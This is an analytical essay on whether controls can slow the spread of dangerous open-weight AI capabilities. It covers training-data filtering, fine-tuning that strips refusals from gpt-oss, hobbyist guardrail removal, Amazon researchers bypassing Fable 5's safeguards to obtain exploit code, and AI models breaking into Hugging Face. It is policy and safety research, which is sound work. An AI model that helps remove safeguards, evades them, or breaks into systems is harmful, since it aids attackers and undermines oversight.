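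Uren (2026) argued in a security newsletter that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos Preview "moot". He was right if the restriction was meant to keep the capability away from criminals permanently, but it still gave defenders several months. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Finding these flaws reduces the harm a later open-weight model can do only where companies fixed them and users installed the updates.

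Publishing a model also helps defenders directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because criminals can change their methods in a week and a hospital cannot. His objection applies most clearly to organisations with old software and few technical staff. A browser maker that sends out weekly updates is in a much better position, although weekly updates were still too slow in the Firefox experiment.

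There is not yet good evidence of how much harm open-weight models have added. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsiders his views after a wave of serious vulnerabilities that people called "Black October". He mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but notes that the industry had suffered large thefts long before. A published vulnerability shows that somebody found a flaw, but not that criminals used it or that an open-weight model helped them.

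### Biology still needs skilled hands

A model that attacks software can try something, see at once whether it worked and try again, thousands of times. A person growing cells may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed, and may not be able to tell the model what went wrong. Even with better advice from a model, a beginner still needs manual skill, equipment and materials.

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks in a real laboratory that resembled steps in producing a virus. About 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not significant.

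That amounts to four or five people in each group, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant either. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

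The trial also can't show how much newer models would help, or how much AI would help someone with a biology degree, who already has the practical skills and may mainly lack specialist knowledge. If open-weight models lag in biology about as much as they do in other fields, hobbyists could download something as capable as the trial's models by the summer of 2026. The trial would then be a fair guide to how much those downloaded models would help a beginner. Closed models have improved a great deal since the trial, and only a new one could show whether a lack of laboratory skill still holds beginners back as much.

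## Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests or keep dangerous material out of its training data. Hobbyists can remove the refusal behavior in minutes with free software. Missing knowledge is harder to add, because somebody has to find the material and train the model on it.

In the most thorough published experiment, removing text related to biological threats from the training data left models with little knowledge of the subject and made them resistant to learning it through extensive further training. Filtering has done much less to limit hacking ability, which depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. It also does little to protect the public if another developer releases an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data.

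### Refusing and not knowing

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it is trained to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text. Developers add refusals later, in a much shorter round of training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" to abilities the model already has. An uncensored model no longer has the refusals, but it still has the knowledge from pretraining.

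OpenAI's researchers confirmed that refusals do little to protect a published model. Before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues rewarded a copy for complying with harmful requests (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The copy soon refused almost nothing and did about as well as before on general tests.

If a model never learned the dangerous material, it lacks the knowledge to help even after someone removes its refusals. To add that knowledge, someone has to collect suitable documents and train the model on them. How much this slows them down depends on how hard the missing material is to find. Good text on biological weapons is scarce and takes an expert to recognise. Pornography is easy to find and recognise, so a filter on sexual images should be easier to undo.

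### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI used an automatic filter to remove pornography from the training images for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, released in November 2022. It had left pornography in the training images for version 1. Users complained that the new model was bad at depicting nudity and celebrities and at imitating artists' styles. The company appears to have trained on sexual images again for its next major version, Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023.

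Kamachee and colleagues counted the fine-tuned models on Civitai for each version. They reported the number of sexual models and the ratio of sexual to other models, from which the remaining columns follow:

| Version | Sexual models | Other models (approximate) | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 75,700 | 33% |
| 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 930 | 17% |
| XL | 19,015 | 27,600 | 41% |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual models than version 1, but it also had about 80 times fewer other models. Most of the difference therefore comes from hobbyists avoiding version 2 for every purpose. If version 2 had been just as unpopular as it was but had the same mix of models as version 1, it would have had about 456 sexual models. It had 186, about 60% fewer.

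That calculation probably understates the filter's effect, because the filter helped make the model unpopular. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues note that changes to the model's design and the community's preferences may also have contributed.

The figures show that few hobbyists taught version 2 what it lacked. Version 1 was still free to download and already had the ability, so the figures don't show that teaching version 2 would have been difficult. For the same reason, the filter mainly led people to use another model and may have done little to reduce the total number of sexual images.

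A developer's statement that it filtered the training data is not enough evidence that the filtering worked. Alibaba reported scoring and filtering all the training data for its video model Wan 2.1 for inappropriate content, but the Wan 2.x family is still hobbyists' main choice for sexual video. The company described the filter in one sentence and did not answer questions from Kamachee and colleagues, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter missed too much or hobbyists put the ability back.

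### Filtering biology out of a language model

O'Brien and colleagues could make a cleaner comparison because they trained their own models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in whether the researchers had first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms taken from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training text. The strict version of the filter deleted the rest. A milder version, used only in the last phase of training, instead passed them to a small AI classifier that could keep those it judged harmless. This cut the share of documents removed in that phase from about 9% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power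 needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. A model can easily score well on such tests without knowing the facts. On the original questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model never saw the choices side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge showed no clear loss.

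To imitate someone trying to restore the knowledge, the researchers trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted for all 10,000 training steps, over ten times longer than models protected by methods applied after pretraining. The experiment stopped there, so nobody knows how much longer the effect would have lasted.

Training for 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which anyone can rent. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle would be finding enough good text. They used a collection whose creators reported spending more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably need more expert help. It is still unknown how much of this material an attacker would need.

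Filtered models could still use information that someone gave them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and a filtered model answered well when it received the relevant summary along with the question. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore explain dangerous material that it found online. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a model adds little, because its user could have run the same search. This is convincing when the user needs a single fact, but less so when the user is a beginner who can find the papers and not understand them.

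The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, using documents that another AI model had rewritten to contain errors. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

All of these results come from small models that answered exam questions. They don't show whether a filtered model the size of Kimi K3, with far more training and the ability to reason at length, could work out some of the information removed from its training data.

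### What an attacker could gain from gpt-oss

OpenAI took a different approach and tried to find out how dangerous other people could make its model. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to what it calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

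Wallace and colleagues considered an adversary who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as that adversary, using OpenAI's own training methods.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the "High" level, on all but one of the company's four biology tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an earlier open-weight model. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological risk from open-weight models.

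For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 practice challenges, which barely helped. Without hints, it failed to break into any of five simulated networks. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools or stopping too soon, and had little to do with security. Such weaknesses disappear as models improve in general, even if nobody trains them maliciously. Fourteen months later, GLM-5.3 was building working attacks on Firefox.

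The tests also suggest that partial filtering may do little. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining. It compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and saw no difference in biology. Filtering may have worked better in *Deep Ignorance* because O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter could find. When only half the documents are removed, a model can still learn a fact from the rest. OpenAI's comparison is also less controlled, because its two models differed in other ways.

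### How much a test before release can prove

OpenAI tested the model that attackers could make from gpt-oss, which matters more than how the original behaves. The result is still a lower limit on the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and someone with better ones might have gone further. But they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, although it published enough detail for readers to see these weaknesses.

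Developers cannot recall published weights, so their safety assessment has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should therefore specify the adversary before testing, including skills, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Otherwise one company may test for a lone amateur and another for a government programme, and both may report that their model is safe. Zhang also quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

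Many developers do not report even a basic version of OpenAI's test. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular families of open-weight video models and found that none mentioned testing the models after harmful fine-tuning.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model whose hacking ability it had deliberately reduced. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during this extra training, although Moonshot had not tried to teach it. The company traced the rise to security material in its general data and security exercises among the model's training tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

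Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
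| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the extra training would have raised the score by about 57 points, and the cuts prevented only 9.5 points, or one sixth, of that gain. The released version is still far better at hacking than K3, and anyone can download it. By Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's model is even better, so an attacker could use that instead.

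K3.1 Pro doesn't show the most that filtering could achieve, because Moonshot began filtering only after K3's original pretraining. The new model therefore started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. Filtering from the beginning might have done more, but it would have required training a new model of nearly three trillion weights. There seem to be no published results on how quickly fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points, but practice material for it is easy to find because hacking competitions publish their challenges.

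The comparison is still valuable because few developers publish scores for the same model with and without a filter. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot also aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because closed models that have been public for at least three months are better at hacking. This rule keeps open-weight models behind closed ones, but lets them become more dangerous as fast as closed models do.

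### Why facts are easier to filter than skills

Earlier attempts to filter toxic text out of training data had disappointing results, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, does not depend on any particular information, so a model can pick it up almost anywhere. But a precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, so a developer can remove them all. They present this as a hypothesis, but it fits their results.

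Filtering should work on the factual part of hacking, such as the details of a known flaw. The rest is much closer to ordinary programming. To find a new flaw, a model has to read code, work out what the code will do with unexpected input, write a small program, run it and learn from the errors, just as a programmer does when fixing bugs. A developer could remove this ability only by making the model worse at programming, and many customers want the model for programming. Moonshot kept the programming ability, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, so it is not surprising that most of the hacking ability remained too.

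A model that has never read about a dangerous virus may still be good at working out why an experiment failed, because the same reasoning applies to harmless experiments. The multiple-choice questions in *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of facts, so they could not detect this skill. A would-be attacker could still get competent laboratory advice from a filtered model, though the model would lack some crucial information.

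### Costs to defenders and researchers

The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about one document in twelve, many of them presumably harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues found no damage on standard tests but warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways those tests miss. They expect better classifiers to remove fewer harmless documents. Even a perfect classifier would remove material that vaccine researchers need, because they study the same viruses as someone planning an attack.

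These researchers can recover some of what they lose by giving the model their own papers. The provider of a closed model could also keep sensitive documents in a separate library and open it only to trusted customers. With a published model, anyone who has the same papers can get the same help as a vaccine laboratory.

Removing dangerous knowledge does more harm in computer security, where defenders often have to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that specialists rarely examine, but its cuts gave those organisations a weaker tool too. Large companies may get access to better closed models, so the cuts mainly hurt small ones.

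Kamachee and colleagues point out that an image model needs the same or nearly the same abilities to make sexual pictures of a consenting adult as of someone who never agreed. Filtering the training data blocks both uses. Some people would accept losing the lawful use to protect victims, but filtering also gives adults with a lawful interest a reason to choose an unfiltered model.

### When one developer does not filter

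Filtering is voluntary, and attackers can choose a model from the least careful developer. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. The Next Web reports that its maker, Z.ai, had published no safety framework for it. The lack of refusals suggests that preventing misuse was not a priority for Z.ai, though a refusal test can't show what was in the training data.

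Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering can still help once a single unfiltered model is available. They use research on piracy to answer the opposing view, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. One study they cite found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find free copies. They expect filtering to have a similar effect on fake intimate images because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill.

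That reply is strongest when the unfiltered model is hard to find or clearly worse. Neither was true of Stable Diffusion 1, and hobbyists kept using it. The reply is also weaker for biological weapons and serious hacking, where a few determined people could do most of the harm and would be willing to search for an unfiltered model. For these uses, a filter delays misuse only until the first unfiltered open-weight model is equally capable. After testing Kimi K3, AISI described the growing hacking ability of open-weight models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

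Developers also have commercial reasons not to be the first to remove dangerous knowledge. Stability AI lost users after it filtered its data, and then appears to have reversed course. Regulation could reduce that disadvantage by applying to competitors too. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, AsiaOne reports. It is unclear whether such rules would cover a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking. If they did, they would affect most of the leading open-weight developers, which are Chinese.

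### Training that resists later changes

Researchers have also tried to make models that have already seen dangerous material resist harmful fine-tuning. One approach, called circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing whenever it encounters a forbidden subject. Other methods simulate tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it.

None of these methods is reliable yet for language models. A few hundred steps of further training, sometimes on harmless text, have usually undone them. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method because it was expensive and had made models less fluent in earlier tests. Methods for image models may work somewhat better. Kamachee and colleagues cite one from 2025 that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones.

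That last condition is essential because people download open-weight models to change them. A model that resisted all fine-tuning would be useless to someone building an emoji translator, and hobbyists would probably choose a different one.

Circuit breaking is more promising as an addition to filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, it made models much worse at using biology papers that researchers gave them, which filtering could not do. Models with both protections generally did best, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

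## Which controls slowed the spread, and how

Controls have slowed the spread of copyable software, designs and models, but usually only for months or a few years, and mainly among people who weren't trying hard to get them. The clearest delays came from controls on companies that could lose customers. Deleting files has usually slowed the spread less, except where the files were hard to replace.

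In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's closed models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. No government could cut off access to a model in this way once its weights are public. Current American and European rules also put little direct pressure on the hobbyists who alter such models.

### What each control slowed

Where nobody knows when an effect ended, the table gives the last date at which somebody checked.

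| Lever | Case | What it slowed | For how long | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export or publication rules | US encryption controls | Strong keys in popular American software, but not PGP | About 5 years | Good on the effect, rough on the length |
| | US rules on gun files | Open publication by American groups, but not copying | Since 2013, with interruptions | Weak |
| Removal by hosts | Reddit's face-swap ban | Public posting, which fell by about 90% from its peak | About 3 years | Fair, though the novelty was also fading |
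| | Civitai's ban on real people | Access to likeness adapters; about a tenth soon reappeared | At least 2 months | Good on files, weak on use |
| | Deletion of uncensored language models | Probably little | Unknown | Weak |
| Withdrawal of payment or computing | Card companies' pressure on Civitai | Access to likeness adapters, by prompting the ban above | At least 2 months | Fair, from the order of events |
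| | Google's ban on face-swap training | Work by people without a good graphics card | Up to 2 years for some | Weak, from forum posts |
| | Loss of MrDeepFakes' supplier | Access to 43,000 videos in one place, but not posting elsewhere | Since May 2025 | Good on the site, weak on the total |
| Control of physical inputs | US rule on gun kits | Untraceable guns in crime, down 37% in California between 2021 and 2025 | About 3 years | Fair |
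| | Ammunition licences | Perhaps the firing of printed guns outside the US | Still in force | Weak |
| Penalties for use | Laws on possessing gun files or posting fake intimate images | Nothing that anyone has measured | Unknown | None yet |
| Choices before release | Filter on Stable Diffusion 2 | Sexual versions of that model, by about 60% | 8 months, until the next major version | Weak, because version 1 stayed available |
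| | Limited release of Mythos Preview | Criminals' access to a model that can attack browsers | About 5 months | Fair, though the tests differ |

Among the delays supported by reasonable evidence, the longest were for encryption and gun kits. Both came from rules on companies that sold a product and could not easily hide from the law or ignore it. A weak rating in the table mostly means that nobody measured the effect, not that someone tested for it and found none.

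### Do controls on files only move them?

In much of the table, controls on files mostly move the files elsewhere, while controls on ease of use, audience or a bottleneck reduce the number of casual users. Volunteers took PGP abroad, and gun designers switched services when platforms banned them. By contrast, the export rules on encryption worked by weakening the browsers ordinary people already had, and Reddit's ban removed an audience that had come across the videos by chance.

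Civitai's ban is an exception. It was a control on files, and most of the files did not reappear on the site where volunteers were uploading them. Preserving 50,000 adapters, many of them obscure, is harder than preserving a famous program, which survives if one person keeps a copy. Somebody has to save each adapter or have the storage to save them all.

Controls on bottlenecks don't always fit the pattern either. After MrDeepFakes lost its supplier and closed, posting rose on other sites, though the closure may not have caused the rise. Google's ban took free computing away from face-swap makers, yet requests for paid videos more than tripled over a period that included the ban. A few hundred skilled people made nearly all the videos on MrDeepFakes, so turning away beginners did little to reduce the supply.

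Making one step easier also has little effect if a different step is the obstacle. Heretic made it far easier to remove guardrails, but applications built on uncensored models had already been multiplying for months because the models had become easy to run.

In these cases, controls seem to have slowed the spread more when people needed longer to replace what was taken away. People can replace a small uncensored model in minutes, but a likeness adapter takes longer. Replacing a graphics card costs money, and a community of experts who answer beginners' questions can take years to rebuild. This explanation comes from the same few cases, so we can't use them to test it.

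The claim about casual users is also partly circular. If "casual" means someone who gives up when access gets harder, then every control deters casual users by definition. A proper test would measure people's skill or commitment before the control took effect and then see who stopped. None of the studies of these cases did that.

### What the record leaves out

Measuring what a control achieved requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The only formal attempt at such an estimate was in the study of deepfake forums after MrDeepFakes closed, and its comparison sections could not account for better image generators. A model hub could get a much better estimate by deleting a randomly chosen half of a set of banned files first, then comparing how often copies of each half appeared elsewhere over the next month. The other half would stay online for that month, which would be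 hard to defend for files that target real people.

The choice of cases creates a different bias. People study PGP, the Liberator and deepfakes because they spread, while a technology that a control stopped early may never become famous. Suppose controls contained 50 of 100 dangerous technologies, and historians wrote about 40 of the failures and 5 of the successes. A reader would find that controls worked in 5 of 45 cases, or 11%, when the true figure was 50%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the bias probably makes controls look less effective than they are.

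Technologies that their makers never release are even harder to count. Moonshot built a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that scored higher on hacking than the one it published, and outsiders know this only because the company reported both scores. If a laboratory abandons a dangerous project without announcing it, researchers have nothing to study. Decisions made before release may therefore be the most underrated control in the table, but without records, researchers can't tell how often they work.

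### Eighteen days of export controls on Claude

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of powerful AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that the review gives no authority for mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used older export law to impose a licence requirement on two models.

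Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order to suspend access arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and covered every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for all customers.

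The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He demanded that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, according to Bloomberg News, which obtained a copy of the letter (republished by News Times, 2026). He also threatened civil and criminal penalties. His stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

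Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

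If those tests are right, attackers could get elsewhere almost everything the order kept from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government may have had evidence that it did not publish. In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

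The department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post on X, in which he cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

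The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, and more staff and computing for joint research. Anthropic made these concessions to get its product back on sale, much as Civitai gave up likeness adapters to keep its card payments. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it for defence.

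### Why the same order could not reach published weights

Anthropic could comply because its models ran only on machines that it or its partners controlled. The developer of a published model cannot shut down the copies that other people have downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work for such models, but only at the right chokepoints.

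Model weights are easier to control by law than remote use of a model. Export rules cover the release of technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that chatbot users send questions and get answers without seeing the weights or the code. Someone who receives the weights has the technology itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the department issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside the export rules. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the rules to remote use. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

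The department could therefore make a stronger legal case for stopping an American company from sending unpublished weights abroad than published ones. The export rules exempt widely distributed software, and the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights left out weights that anyone could download, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later. The government could try to remove the exemption for AI, as it did for encryption in the 1990s, but it would then have to pursue thousands of copies, many of them on foreign servers. Most of the leading open-weight developers are also Chinese, and they don't need an American licence to put a file online in China.

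A licence to publish weights would also revive the argument in Bernstein's encryption case. The judges in that case objected mainly to officials' unchecked discretion, and Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech because the courts have not decided, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Weights are harder to classify as speech than Bernstein's code, because nobody can read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks.

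### The American review and its exemption

Under the narrow, voluntary review that Trump ordered on 2 June, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose which partners get it early.

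Officials explained the finished framework to companies in early August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*) reported that it covers only closed American models with leading hacking ability and exempts American open-weight models. The review is voluntary, but industry executives told the newspaper that skipping it would be risky. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), so outsiders can't easily check how officials apply it.

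This exemption seems backwards. If testers miss a danger in a closed model, its developer can add a filter later, as Anthropic did, but nobody can correct the copies of an open-weight model. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models, which the framework exempts. An article in Tech Policy Press argues on these grounds that developers of open-weight models should have to reduce foreseeable risks, though it calls a ban on such models a terrible idea.

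The exemption may not matter much yet. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the closed models when it came out in December, so a review limited to models with leading hacking ability would probably not have covered it. Governments can also test open-weight models without a framework, as British and American officials did with Kimi K3. The officials had no power to stop the release, though, and Moonshot went ahead with it.

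### What European and Chinese rules can reach

The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must assess the risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can inspect models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

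These powers should influence what large companies do before they publish, including foreign companies that want European customers, but they are much less useful against hobbyists. The law uses the computing power spent on training as a sign that a model may be dangerous. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warned that such thresholds miss small models that are dangerous anyway. He cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate, a developer would need only about a seventh as much after two years, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models. Thresholds are also no use against the removal of guardrails, because it takes so little computing.

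China requires developers to pass a security assessment and register before offering an AI service to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who dispute the claim that China does not regulate AI, report that more than 700 models had registered by the end of 2025. But in the British and American tests, K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, so the assessments evidently don't ensure that a published model refuses to hack. Chinese restrictions on releasing weights would affect hobbyists more than either the American review or the European fines, since about half of new uncensored models build on Chinese ones. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected Beijing to lose patience with the release of increasingly capable models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

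### Acting on the few accounts that make most copies

In 10a Labs' count of uncensored models, three accounts made about half of the compressed copies. Hubs could act on those three much more easily than on the roughly one thousand accounts that remove guardrails.

Closing these accounts would also affect many people who have nothing to do with uncensored models, because at least one of the three converts models of all kinds. A hub could instead ask repackagers to stop converting models that advertise the removal of guardrails, and close only the accounts that refuse. The risk of losing their audience would give the hub influence over repackagers, as it gave Reddit and Civitai influence over their users.

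The effect would probably be greatest on obscure models, which have few compressed copies. Most of the popular models would still be available after losing one or two copies, and other hobbyists could take over the work of compressing them.

Changing the catalogue of the program that many applications rely on might affect more casual users, but neither measure would do much to stop someone who can compress a model without help.

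### Is a few months' delay worth the cost?

Critics think controls on open-weight models are futile, harmful or both. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of restrictions on selling advanced chips to China failed to widen America's lead and pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of traffic among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that foreign customers learned from the June order not to depend on American AI. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could use it across borders.

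This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their makers had been able to buy all the chips they wanted, and traffic on OpenRouter also reflects price. Z.ai can't have built GLM-5.2 in a day, so the order at most helped it promote the model. The argument also concerns competition between countries, and a policy that fails to keep the United States ahead of China could still delay a criminal.

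Other objections apply more directly to hobbyists. An article in Just Security argues that export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, and would still do little about misuse inside the United States. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports the Business Software Alliance's case that these models lower the cost of AI across many industries. The alliance represents software companies, which benefit from those lower costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends that countries without leading AI companies keep open-weight models as a hedge, because the US government has shown that it can cut off closed ones in a day.

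Defenders sometimes need these models too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company could not use closed models to analyse the attack because their safeguards did not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and says it went through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Uren uses this case to argue against banning foreign open-weight models.

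Those who favour controls generally claim only that they delay the spread, and think even a few months matter because defenders can use the time. How much the delay helps depends heavily on how fast people install updates. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw five months before an open-weight model can exploit it, and the software's maker fixes it at once. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines are updated each month, only about 3% are still exposed after five months. If it takes a year to update half of them, as it might with neglected hospital equipment, 75% are still exposed.

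The delay also helps only if defenders get the capability first. The limited release of Mythos Preview gave selected organisations time to find and report flaws before criminals had anything similar. But for two weeks, the June order took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it for defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had also weakened allies' cyber defences. The months before an open-weight model matches a closed one are therefore most useful when the developer shares the closed model selectively, and a blanket ban can waste that time.

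No software update protects people from fake intimate images. Delaying access to image tools spares those who would have become victims during the delay, but people are no safer once it ends. A lasting reduction in casual use of these tools is therefore more valuable than a short delay for everyone.

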